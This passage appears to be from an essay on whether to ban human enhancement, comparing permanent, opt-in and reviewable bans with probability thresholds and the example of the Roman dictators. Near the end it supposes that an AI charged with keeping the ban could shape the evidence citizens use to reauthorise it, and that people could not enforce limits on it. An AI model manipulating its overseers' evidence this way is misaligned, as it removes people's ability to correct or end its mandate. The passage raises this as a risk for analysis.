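If she must choose between a permanent ban and changing everyone, she should choose the ban. She would need to be more than 30 per cent confident in transhumanism to prefer changing everyone. The threshold falls to about 17 per cent if individuals can opt in, because those who want enhancement can have it and unmodified human life continues.

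The result depends on people remaining free to choose whether to change. If there were more than a one in six chance that competition would push everyone into changing, the permanent ban would again be better. A powerful AI could reduce that risk by guaranteeing unmodified people a good living, so that nobody would need a better memory to keep a job.

The reviewable ban does best in the table. It beats the permanent ban as long as the review has more than about a 65 per cent chance of reaching the right answer, whichever view is correct. An exception for treatments that people can stop taking, such as a drug that slows ageing, would help those who would otherwise die before the review, without committing anyone else.

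These averages depend on both views measuring value in the same units. A longtermist would replace the 100 with a vastly larger number, and a 20 per cent chance of being right would then easily justify permission.

It would also be hard to ensure that the review was genuine. Rost discusses the dictators of the Roman republic, who received full authority in emergencies for at most six months. Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks such limits worked because other Romans could enforce them, and citizens could not enforce limits on an AI far more capable than they were. He considers an arrangement that people must periodically reauthorise, under which the ban would at least lapse if they did not renew it. But an AI with the goal of keeping the ban could shape the evidence they relied on.

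A useful review would also need some enhanced volunteers to learn from, so the ban could not be complete in the meantime.
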